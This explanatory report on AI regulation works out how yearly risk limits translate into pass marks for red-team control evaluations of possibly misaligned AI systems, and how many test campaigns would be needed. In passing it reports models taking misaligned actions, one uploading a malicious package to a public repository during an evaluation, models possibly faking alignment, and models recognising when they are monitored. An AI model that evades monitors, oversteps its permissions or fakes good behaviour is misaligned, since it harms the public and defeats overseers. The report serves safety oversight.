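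The probability is stated per year mainly by convention. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, explains that a fixed interval keeps estimates consistent. Without one, a developer could make a risk look small by quoting it per day.

### One attempt or a thousand

A campaign may consist of one attempt or of many. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the system makes 1,000 attempts and nobody acts on the failures, the chance that at least one succeeds is

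1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996%

Now suppose the operator shuts the system down permanently the first time it detects an attempt. Call the chance that an attempt succeeds *s*, and the chance that the operator detects it in time *d*. If neither happens, the system can try again. With *s* at 1% and *d* at 49%, half of all attempts end with neither. The system therefore has a 1% chance of succeeding on its first attempt, a 0.5% chance of surviving to a second attempt and succeeding then, a 0.25% chance of doing so on the third, and so on. These chances add up to

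*s*/(*s* + *d*) = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.49) = 2%

The system's overall chance of success cannot exceed 2%, however many attempts it makes. In the first case, success was almost certain, even though the safeguards were just as hard to defeat on any single attempt. The results differ because the operator responds differently after an alarm.

Operators may well respond less firmly than this. If an operator restarts the system unchanged after each alarm and stops restarting it only at the tenth, the chance of success rises to about 18%. An operator with millions of paying customers would be tempted to do something similar, especially if most alarms are false.

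False alarms also reduce *d*, which should count only detections that someone acts on. If a monitor flags 70% of attempts and staff recognise 70% of those flags as genuine, *d* is 49%. If false alarms overwhelm the staff and they recognise only 10%, *d* falls to 7% and the system's overall chance of success is 12.5%. A developer that reported only its monitor's flag rate would miss this.

The 2% figure also assumes that attempts come one after another. If 100 copies of the system each made an attempt before the operator could react, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%. The 2% figure further assumes that every attempt is equally hard, but a system might learn from its failures or wait until a safeguard had stopped working.

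As with aircraft, a failed safeguard may go unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks, not subversion. Suppose a safeguard holds attacks to a 1% success rate while it is on, but is off for a tenth of the year without anyone noticing, and every attack succeeds while it is off. An attack at a random time would then have about an 11% chance of success.

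A regulator should therefore write the shutdown rule into the approval and have each red-team campaign end when that rule would end a real deployment. Otherwise, the test could measure a different arrangement from the one the operator runs.

### Working back to a pass mark

A regulator that has chosen a yearly limit can run the chain backwards. Take a limit of 1 in 10,000 (the next section discusses where such figures come from), and again suppose that the chance of an attempt and the chance of harm are both 0.1:

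highest chance of success allowed = (1/10,000) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 1%

The hypothetical system, at 2%, would fail. But the answer depends heavily on the other two probabilities.

| Chance of an attempt | Chance of harm | Highest chance of success allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the last row, the system would pass even if the safeguards failed every time. If a developer persuaded the regulator to accept 0.001 as the chance of an attempt, the control evaluation would therefore have no effect on whether the system passed.

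These pass marks apply to whole campaigns. If the red team reports success per attempt, the regulator has to convert the pass marks to per-attempt limits, which depend on how the operator responds to detections. To keep a campaign's chance of success to 1%, each attempt may succeed about 1 time in 200 if the first detection ends the deployment and *d* is 49%. If the system can make 1,000 attempts that nobody acts on, the limit is about 1 in 100,000.

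### How likely is an attempt?

Developers have published ratings of the overall risk from misaligned models. That risk depends partly on the chance that a model attempts to cause harm. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". One reason it gave was that it believed the model had no dangerous coherent goals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case and agreed with the rating, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident in the rating because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

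A few weeks with no recorded misbehavior are good evidence against a system that misbehaves constantly, but weak evidence about a rare event. If a system had a 10% chance of attempting subversion over a year, spread evenly, it would have about a 99% chance of going six weeks without an attempt. The record also leaves out any attempt that nobody noticed.

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen the model take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, but did not think this made significant harm much more likely. It rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to the blog post that described the classifier gap. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest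 Model Report* (2026) notes that the August report cites recent cyber incidents.

The calculation needs a number for how likely an attempt is, so a rating such as "low" cannot be used. A change from "very low" to "low" could mean that an attempt is twice as likely or ten times as likely, and the pass mark should become stricter by the same factor. According to MIRI's essay, no major AI company was known to have published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied.

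One of the incidents shows why such an estimate would be hard to make. During a cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer and ran the model again, and it still took offensive actions. Someone who believed the written reasoning might attribute the incident to confusion, while someone who gave more weight to the second run would expect similar behaviour in real use. Their estimates of the chance of an attempt could therefore be very different.

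In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the risk more systematically. They used 29 tasks to score 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores together. They also tested the models in 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model completed a harmful goal and the monitor missed it. Models with higher combined scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be perfect). The correlation fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios as well as models.

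The combined score is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is not a probability. No model scored above 0.17, yet Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the cases. The researchers built the cases to bring out bad behaviour, so even the failure rate does not show how often a deployed system would misbehave in a year of ordinary work.

### From subversion to harm

The chance that a successful attack causes harm depends on which outcome the regulator prohibits. Most successful attempts to copy a confidential file to an outside computer would kill nobody, but many successful attempts to cut the power to a hospital might kill someone. A regulator can bring this chance near 1, and avoid guessing it, by prohibiting an outcome close to the harm. However, the red team would then need harmless stand-ins for more of the attack, which would make the test less realistic. Nuclear regulators face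 the same choice when they decide whether to limit core damage or releases of radioactive material.

Researchers who study loss of control have mostly declined to estimate how likely its outcomes are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compare 12 scenarios by severity and by how hard they would be to stop. They sort outcomes into "deviation", which is relatively easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but could still be contained, and "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction. A single act of subversion could lead to any of these, so each would need its own probability, but they estimate none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise maps the routes to disaster without giving numerical probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, few methods exist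 for assigning probabilities to such scenarios.

Repair times and system permissions give regulators some firmer evidence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as a situation in which people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. On this view, harm is less likely if the operator can restore sabotaged code within an hour than if it needs a month. A regulator can time the repair in a drill. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting what a system can reach and what it has permission to do, partly because researchers understand its capabilities and tendencies poorly. An inspector can check a list of permissions much more easily than a claim about a system's aims.

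Even so, the result is very uncertain. Suppose a control evaluation measured the chance of success perfectly, at 1% (a later section covers sampling error). If the chance of an attempt and the chance of harm could each be anywhere from 0.01 to 1, the yearly risk could range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

The probabilities of attempting subversion and of succeeding may also rise together. Huang and colleagues found that three Qwen models scored 18% to 33% higher on misaligned motives when they reasoned at length before acting, and were also generally more capable. Suppose a developer has one of two kinds of system and cannot tell which. One kind has a 2% chance of attempting subversion and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it tries, while the other has chances of 18% and 1.9%. Multiplying the averages, 10% and 1%, gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack. The correct figure is about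 1.7 in 1,000, because most attempts would come from the kind of system more likely to succeed.

Outside events could have the same effect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that wars between smaller powers could make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems, give those systems riskier powers and make problems harder to detect. The paper gives no figures for these effects, but if such a war broke out, a developer's peacetime estimates of these probabilities could all be too low at once.

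### Should a regulator assume that the system will try?

A regulator could avoid estimating the chance of an attempt by assuming it is 100%. In the earlier example, this would lower the maximum allowed chance of success from 1% to 0.1%.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is unconditional because it accounts for the chance that the system never attempts to cause harm. A conditional limit would cap the chance of harm given an attempt, so it needs a different figure. A regulator that sets the chance of an attempt to 1 but keeps a figure chosen as an unconditional limit is choosing to accept less risk, and should say so.

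The case for assuming an attempt is that a control argument is valuable because it still holds if everyone is wrong about the system's aims. Suppose a developer lowers its risk estimate by assuming a 0.1 chance of an attempt, because the system behaved well in alignment tests. If the system was faking, the estimate is ten times too low in the situation the control argument was meant for. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that current alignment assessments might not catch a model that consistently pursued bad aims and was good at avoiding detection.

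Others object that assuming an attempt ignores evidence about a system's aims. A system whose attempts had a 0.5% chance of success would pass if the chance of an attempt were 10%, but fail if the regulator assumed an attempt, even if years of research had shown its aims to be good. If the system were helping to develop vaccines, rejecting it could lead to deaths. Developers would also have less reason to improve a system's aims if doing so never helped them win approval.

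Developers may also find it hard to keep the arguments separate. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes a plan to argue separately that a model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not want to, and that the company would stop it if it tried. This did not quite work, because it was becoming doubtful that models were incapable of simple forms of sabotage. If a developer can no longer argue that its model is incapable, and the regulator ignores the model's aims, the safety case depends entirely on the safeguards.

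Evidence about a model's aims has some value, as the objection says, but a regulator needs to know how much. Redwood Research suggests that developers could in theory measure a model's ability to evade detection and use the result to decide how far to trust the assessment of its aims. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models scored an average of 0.71 out of 1 for awareness of their situation, including whether someone was monitoring them, but only about 0.2 for hiding their abilities and for sabotage. The models' ability to recognise monitoring makes these low scores less reassuring.

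For now, a regulator would do better to let evidence of bad aims tighten the pass mark, but limit how far evidence of good aims can loosen it. It could cap the chance of harm at 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of harm given an attempt at 1 in 1,000. If a successful attempt has a 10% chance of causing harm, the second cap allows at most a 1% chance that an attempt succeeds, however trustworthy the system seems. If evidence put the chance of an attempt at 50%, the first cap would lower that to 0.2%.

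This has the same effect as refusing to accept any claim that a system has less than a 0.1 chance of making an attempt, much as British nuclear regulators refused to accept claims of very low failure rates for software. The 0.1 figure would still be a judgement about AI systems' aims, but the regulator would make it once for all applicants, so developers could not argue for a lower one in each application.

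## What probability limits have been proposed for advanced AI, and what pass marks follow?

The previous section's yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 was only an example. None of the laws and bills described earlier sets a probability limit for AI catastrophes, so most proposals come from researchers. Some concern human extinction. For smaller disasters, a regulator would have to borrow a figure from another industry.

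### One in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the extinction risk people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He wanted confidence that AI was no more dangerous than background hazards such as asteroids.

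Russell also argued, as Whitworth (2025) reports in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. He concluded that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous.

The reactor argument is weak. The NRC's figure for core damage is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times looser than Russell's starting point. Applying the same reasoning to the NRC's figure would allow an extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. It is also unclear why the limit for extinction should be only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which might kill nobody.

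The asteroid comparison is better because it doesn't depend on what any regulator permits. If AI added no more risk than nature already does, humanity's prospects would be much the same. However, people live with asteroid risk because they have no choice, so the comparison shows that the added risk would be small, not that anyone has accepted it.

Russell's multiples imply a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. Whitworth lists executives' estimates of 10% (Sundar Pichai of Google), 20% (Musk) and 25% (Amodei), but these are for catastrophic harm in general and have no stated period. A 10% risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year if spread over a century, or about 1 in 100 per year if spread over a decade. Both figures are at least 100,000 times Russell's limit.

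### Calculating the odds first

Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner, wants companies to calculate the odds of losing control of a superintelligent system before they release it. He calls this probability the "Compton constant", after Arthur Compton, a physicist who made safety calculations before the first nuclear test. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark calculated a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he thinks several companies using a standard method would create political pressure for safety measures.

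Tegmark is asking for an estimate, not a limit, so a company could publish a figure of 5% and carry on. But if the true figure is anywhere near 90%, the system would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 as well as one of 1 in 100 million. The choice between those limits matters only once estimates are much lower.

Companies would also struggle to make the calculation. Physicists in 1945 could work from measurements of how atoms behave. When asked whether there is a reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. If every company used the same method, they might all agree on a wrong figure.

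### Bridges and reactors

Another argument is that AI should meet at least the standards that engineers already meet for bridges and reactors. The US bridge design code aims for a failure probability of about 1 in 4,300 over a 75-year life, or roughly 1 in 320,000 per year. It seems inconsistent to accept a higher risk from AI, with millions of lives at stake, than society allows for a bridge that puts dozens at risk.

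This is a good argument against tolerating a 1% chance of catastrophe, unless the benefits of AI justify a looser limit (discussed in a later section). But it doesn't give a specific limit, because industries disagree. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many limit the risk to one person to 1 in a million per year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, acceptable yearly probabilities range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

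Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in a million chance of such an accident is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, anything above 1 in a billion is unacceptable. A developer told to match other industries could therefore choose between standards that differ by a factor of 1,000 or more.

### Limits that inform a decision

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set risk thresholds, but they think these should only inform decisions while estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. An estimate above the threshold might oblige a developer to notify its board or the regulator, either of which could have a veto. It might also trigger further in-depth tests, perhaps by outsiders. A developer could go ahead despite a high estimate if it had good reasons to distrust it.

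They still see several advantages in stating a threshold. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to rationalize the risk after seeing an estimate. If it measures different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, it can also see where more safety work would do the most good. As estimates improve, the threshold can play a larger part in the decision.

A company can always find some reason to distrust an estimate of AI risk. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way, but it also has detailed regulations to rely on. An AI regulator could make the threshold one-sided. An estimate above the limit would block approval until the developer reduced the risk or showed that the estimate was wrong, but an estimate below the limit would never be enough for approval by itself. This rule would sometimes delay a safe system because of a pessimistic estimate, which seems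 reasonable when the possible harm is severe.

Anthropic's ratings of the risk from its own models went from "very low" to "low" during 2026. These ratings are less useful to a regulator, because readers can tell that the company thinks the risk has risen but not whether it has crossed anyone's limit. Koessler and colleagues observe that qualitative risk thresholds, such as a rule to proceed only if the risk is low, appear to be very uncommon in regulation. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice nevertheless lets developers express a risk estimate as a word, such as "moderate", or as a range of percentages.

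The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment, safeguards that fail, and abilities that improve after testing. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave this margin out when they apply their thresholds.

### Compared with what?

Developers can avoid an absolute limit by assessing marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk in some baseline situation. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use many baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous models and competitors' models. Transport regulators in Europe have a related rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones.

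Measuring marginal risk makes sense for dangers that exist without AI. Criminals would attack computer networks anyway, so it would be odd to blame a model for every attack. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk in such cases, as long as developers report the increase in absolute terms. They point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

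Without AI systems there would be no risk of subversion, so the marginal subversion risk of a deployment is its total subversion risk, unless the developer counts other companies' systems in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers do this, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

A moving baseline has a similar flaw. Suppose a regulator lets each new model be up to 20% riskier than the one before. After ten releases, the risk could be six times as high, although no single step looked alarming. Ziosi and colleagues cite concerns about this "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises undetected. For control evaluations, a regulator should therefore limit total risk, not just the increase from one model to the next.

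### From 50 deaths to a pass mark

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's safety regulator, HSE, proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plants that one company runs on one site. AI laws are concerned with accidents of almost the same size, though California's severity threshold also counts serious injuries.

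The figure comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to nearby residents, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE described its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and warned that they might not be valid for very different risks, such as burst dams or crowd crushes. An AI system differs from a chemical works at least as much as a dam does. The figure can therefore illustrate the method but can't justify a pass mark.

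HSE has also applied the figure less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the only concern is the number of people who might die in a single accident. Companies were to make cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily. HSE said in 2025 that it was moving the 2001 framework to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

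Suppose an AI regulator adopts 1 in 5,000 as the total yearly risk from 20 similar deployments and gives each an equal share:

1/5,000 ÷ 20 = 1/100,000 per year for each deployment

As in the previous section, let the chance of an attempt and the chance that a successful attempt causes the harm both be 0.1:

highest chance of success allowed = 1/100,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1%

The red team could succeed in at most 1 campaign in 1,000. The hypothetical system from earlier sections, at 2 in 100, would miss this pass mark by a factor of 20. Changing the assumptions moves the pass mark a long way:

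| Assumptions | Yearly limit per deployment | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 deployment | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 100 deployments | 1 in 500,000 | 0.02% |
| Half the total kept back for future systems | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Chance of an attempt is 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Chance of an attempt is 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Chance of harm is 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
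| 100 deployments, and both chances are 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.0002% |

The regulator accepts the same total risk, 1 in 5,000, in every row, but the highest pass mark is 10,000 times the lowest. Agreeing on the total risk would therefore not be enough to set the pass mark.

HSE's practice suggests that the starting figure may be too lenient for AI. The limit of 1 in 5,000 was for existing sites, where safety improvements can be expensive. An AI system awaiting approval is more like a proposal to build new homes near a chemical plant. HSE is stricter about such proposals, because refusing permission costs much less than altering what is already there. It advises against most housing developments where a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000.

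### Per model, per company or worldwide?

HSE's limit applies to each site separately. The calculation above is stricter because it treats all 20 deployments as one site. A regulator could instead allow each deployment a risk of 1 in 5,000 per year. The pass mark would then be 2%, the hypothetical system would just pass, and the combined risk from 20 such systems would be about 1 in 250 per year.

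A limit for each company falls between these. If five companies each had four deployments, the pass mark would be 0.5% and the combined risk about 1 in 1,000. This makes each company answerable for everything it runs, and lets it decide which of its systems most need better safeguards. But every new company would add to the combined risk.

A worldwide limit comes closest to what people care about, because a death caused by an AI system is just as bad when its developer has kept within a company limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest that thresholds may need to count harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally. But no regulator can license every system in the world. A national regulator could set aside part of the worldwide limit for foreign systems, though its own developers would then face stricter pass marks because of risks they did not create.

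Whatever the total covers, the regulator has to divide it among systems. Equal shares are simple. Shares in proportion to use would be fairer but would need frequent revision. Both methods make it hard to add systems later. If 20 systems have used up the total, the regulator must turn away the next applicant, accept more risk, or tighten the pass mark for systems that people already rely on. Reserving half the total for later applicants would postpone this choice.

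The regulator also has to decide whether subversion gets its own limit or shares one with other AI risks. US rocket launches, for example, used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit, about the sum of the three, replaced them, so an operator whose rocket poses little toxic danger can now use more of the allowance for debris. If subversion, biological weapons and cyberattacks were each allotted a third of the AI total, the pass mark in the main example would fall from 0.1% to about 0.03%. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers tend to judge each risk separately and often give no criteria for judging the total risk.

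Adding up the risks of separate deployments gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one fails, but it can badly understate the size of the accident. If all 20 deployments use the same model, one flaw could make them fail together and kill far more than 50 people.

### How much stricter for more deaths?

A limit on accidents that kill "50 or more" treats 50 deaths and 5 million deaths alike, so a regulator would need stricter limits for larger accidents. One approach keeps the expected number of deaths constant, so an accident 100 times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit tightens faster as deaths increase. Koessler and colleagues give it as 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths, with the permitted probability falling as the square of the number of deaths, so an accident 100 times as deadly must be 10,000 times as rare.

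Starting from HSE's figure, the two approaches soon diverge:

| Deaths | Constant expected deaths | Dutch approach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 500,000 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 billion |

The case for constant expected deaths is that each life counts equally. Under the steeper rule, a regulator might spend more to prevent one death in a huge accident than to prevent several in small ones. But a very large accident can overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths that the first estimate may have left out. The steeper rule also leaves room for error in the estimates for the largest accidents, which are the least reliable.

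A regulator could instead keep the limit roughly the same however many people could die, but require more effort to reduce the risk below it when that number is higher. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that the number of people who might die at once should affect whether the cost of a safety measure is judged grossly disproportionate. A company whose plant could kill thousands would then have to buy protections that a less dangerous plant could do without.

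The pass mark depends as much on the limit's starting point as on its slope. For 50 deaths, the Dutch formula itself gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million per year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's limit. With 20 deployments and the same two chances of 0.1, the pass mark would be 1 success in 500,000 campaigns.

### Does extinction belong on the same scale?

Extending HSE's limit for an accident killing 50 people to one killing 8 billion, while holding expected deaths constant, gives a limit of about 1 in 800 billion per year. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million is 8,000 times looser. It allows an expected 80 deaths a year, as many as from 8,000 industrial sites that each just meet HSE's limit. The Dutch approach would give a limit of roughly 1 in 100 billion billion, and no calculation about AI could support a claim that precise.

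Putting extinction on the same scale at least makes people face such comparisons. It also guards against a regulator that worries about chemical accidents but ignores anything larger because it seems like science fiction. But it also treats extinction as only a bigger accident. Regulators could study what went wrong at Three Mile Island and change their approach, but nobody could do so after an extinction, which would also prevent all future generations from existing. HSE accepted that society may refuse some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are "too extreme".

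Taken literally, that view would rule out every system with any chance of causing extinction. Nobody can prove that the chance is zero, so the view could rule out almost any advanced AI, and perhaps other technologies too.

An extinction limit also gives no usable pass mark, because nobody knows how likely a successful attempt would be to lead to extinction. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million could be split equally among 20 deployments, each with a 0.1 chance of an attempt. If a successful attempt had a 0.1 chance of leading to extinction, the red team could succeed in at most 1 campaign in 20 million. If that chance were 1 in a million, the red team could succeed in up to 1 campaign in 200. The hypothetical system, with a red-team success rate of 2%, would fail in both cases.

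Regulators would do better to use a numerical scale for disasters from which societies could recover, and to handle extinction with fixed requirements. The FAA prohibits aircraft designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. An AI regulator could similarly forbid developers from giving a system, whatever its test score, any access or authority that would let one successful act of subversion grow until humans could not stop it. Inspectors would still have to judge how much access is too much, but they would not have to estimate the odds of extinction.

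### What do people who bear the risk have to agree to?

Russell also objects to who is making the decision. He asked in Whitworth's interview who gave developers the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a similar warning from him that, unlike people who play Russian roulette, the developers would be risking everyone else's lives as well as their own.

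A regulator can't require everyone's consent, because a single refusal would block a technology. Democracies usually let representatives decide. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* from IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, explains that in Britain, Parliament defines the public attitude to major industrial hazards, with advice from experts and in consultation with those who may benefit or suffer.

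HSE's figure has some of this legitimacy because ministers who answered to voters judged the risk at Canvey Island. But they were judging particular chemical plants, so their approval doesn't extend to AI. Russell's figure is one expert's opinion of what the human race would accept. Regulators could test such opinions through public consultation or citizens' panels before setting a limit.

Even a vote in Congress would exclude most of the people affected. An AI catastrophe could kill people in countries that had no say in the decision and got little of the benefit. A regulator could respond with a stricter limit, as HSE does for risks imposed on the public. HSE's factor of ten would cut the pass mark in the main example from 0.1% to 0.01%. That would protect people abroad better, but they still would not have agreed to the risk. Publishing the limit and the estimated risk of each approved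 system would at least let their governments object or ban the system in their own countries.

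## Can testing show that a strict limit has been met?

The main example in the previous section led to a pass mark of 0.1%, or at most 1 success in 1,000 campaigns. If a red team ran 1,000 campaigns and never succeeded, that would not be enough to show that the system met the pass mark, because a system with a true success rate of 0.2%, twice the pass mark, would produce the same result about 1 time in 7.

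### How many clean campaigns are enough?

Take a system whose true success rate is exactly at the limit, *p*. Each campaign against it fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent campaigns all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A regulator that wants 95% confidence needs enough campaigns to bring this probability down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

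The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

| Pass mark | Clean campaigns needed | Cost at an invented $100 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | $30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $300,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | $3 million |
| 1 in 500,000 | About 1.5 million | $150 million |
| 1 in 20 million | About 60 million | $6 billion |

The last two pass marks come from the previous section. One follows from its strictest assumptions about accidents that kill 50 people, and the other from Russell's limit on extinction.

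In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) also arrives at 299 trials for a 1% rate and shows that a small test reveals little about rarer harms. An evaluator who initially considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44% chance after 520 clean trials, the size of one public benchmark.

"95% confidence" means that a system at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, not that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe. If 90 of 100 applicants submitted systems at the limit and the other 10 submitted systems ten times safer, four or five of the systems at the limit would pass, along with about seven of the safer ones. More than a third of the approved systems would then be at the limit.

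By the same mathematics, two successes in 100 campaigns against the hypothetical system from earlier sections are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 6%.

### What the formula takes for granted

The formula requires campaigns to be independent and equally likely to succeed, but a red team's campaigns usually are not. If a team tries 30 strategies 100 times each, and each strategy either always works or never does, the 3,000 campaigns provide no more information than 30. If no campaign succeeded, the result would then support a limit of about 10%, not 0.1%. A good red team also learns from its failures, so its later campaigns differ from its earlier ones.

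A regulator can deal with this by separating the search for an attack strategy from the test itself. The red team first looks for its best strategy for as long as its budget allows. It then uses that strategy in new campaigns, on varied tasks, against an unchanged system, and only those campaigns count toward the result. The result still applies only to the best strategy the team found.

The campaigns must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that engineers could not predict its reliability in one environment from tests in another. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting each class of result by how often it occurs in practice, to partly correct for tests with the wrong mixture of cases.

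Half the campaigns in a test might involve office work, where the red team never succeeds, and half might involve server maintenance, where it succeeds 2% of the time. Its overall success rate is then 1%. If maintenance makes up only a tenth of the system's real work, weighting the results by workload lowers the rate to 0.2%. This weighting is suitable for estimating the risk of accidents, but a system intent on subversion could wait for the maintenance jobs, so the regulator should use the 2% figure.

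### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Software engineers ran into the limits of testing long before anyone proposed control evaluations. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still average 114 years.

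Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead people to expect. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance that software which has run for *t* hours without failing will run for another *s* hours is

*t*/(*t* + *s*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. Someone with a strong prior belief in the software could accept less testing. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to expect a million failure-free hours must believe in the million from the start, so the test adds almost nothing.

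Fixing bugs as they appear does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate fell with each fix. They estimated that it would take about 340,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the required reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

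Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could demonstrate even this reliability in about 16 months. AI control evaluations have some of this advantage because the pass mark limits successes per campaign, not per hour, and developers can run many campaigns at once. Testing could therefore show that a system meets a pass mark of 0.1%, but a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion campaigns without a success.

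An AI regulator could still announce a limit that nobody can test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in testing. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million at Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini had criticised aviation for requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, certifying software on the basis of the development assurance described earlier.

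### Who pays when the test is wrong?

A test can pass a system that is too risky or fail one that is safe enough. Engineers call the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false failure the producer's risk. With AI, a false pass exposes the public to harm, while a false failure costs the developer money and deprives others of any benefits the system would have brought.

Requiring a clean result protects the public, but it can penalize developers whose systems meet the limit. If the limit is 1%, a system with a true rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of failing a test that requires 299 clean campaigns.

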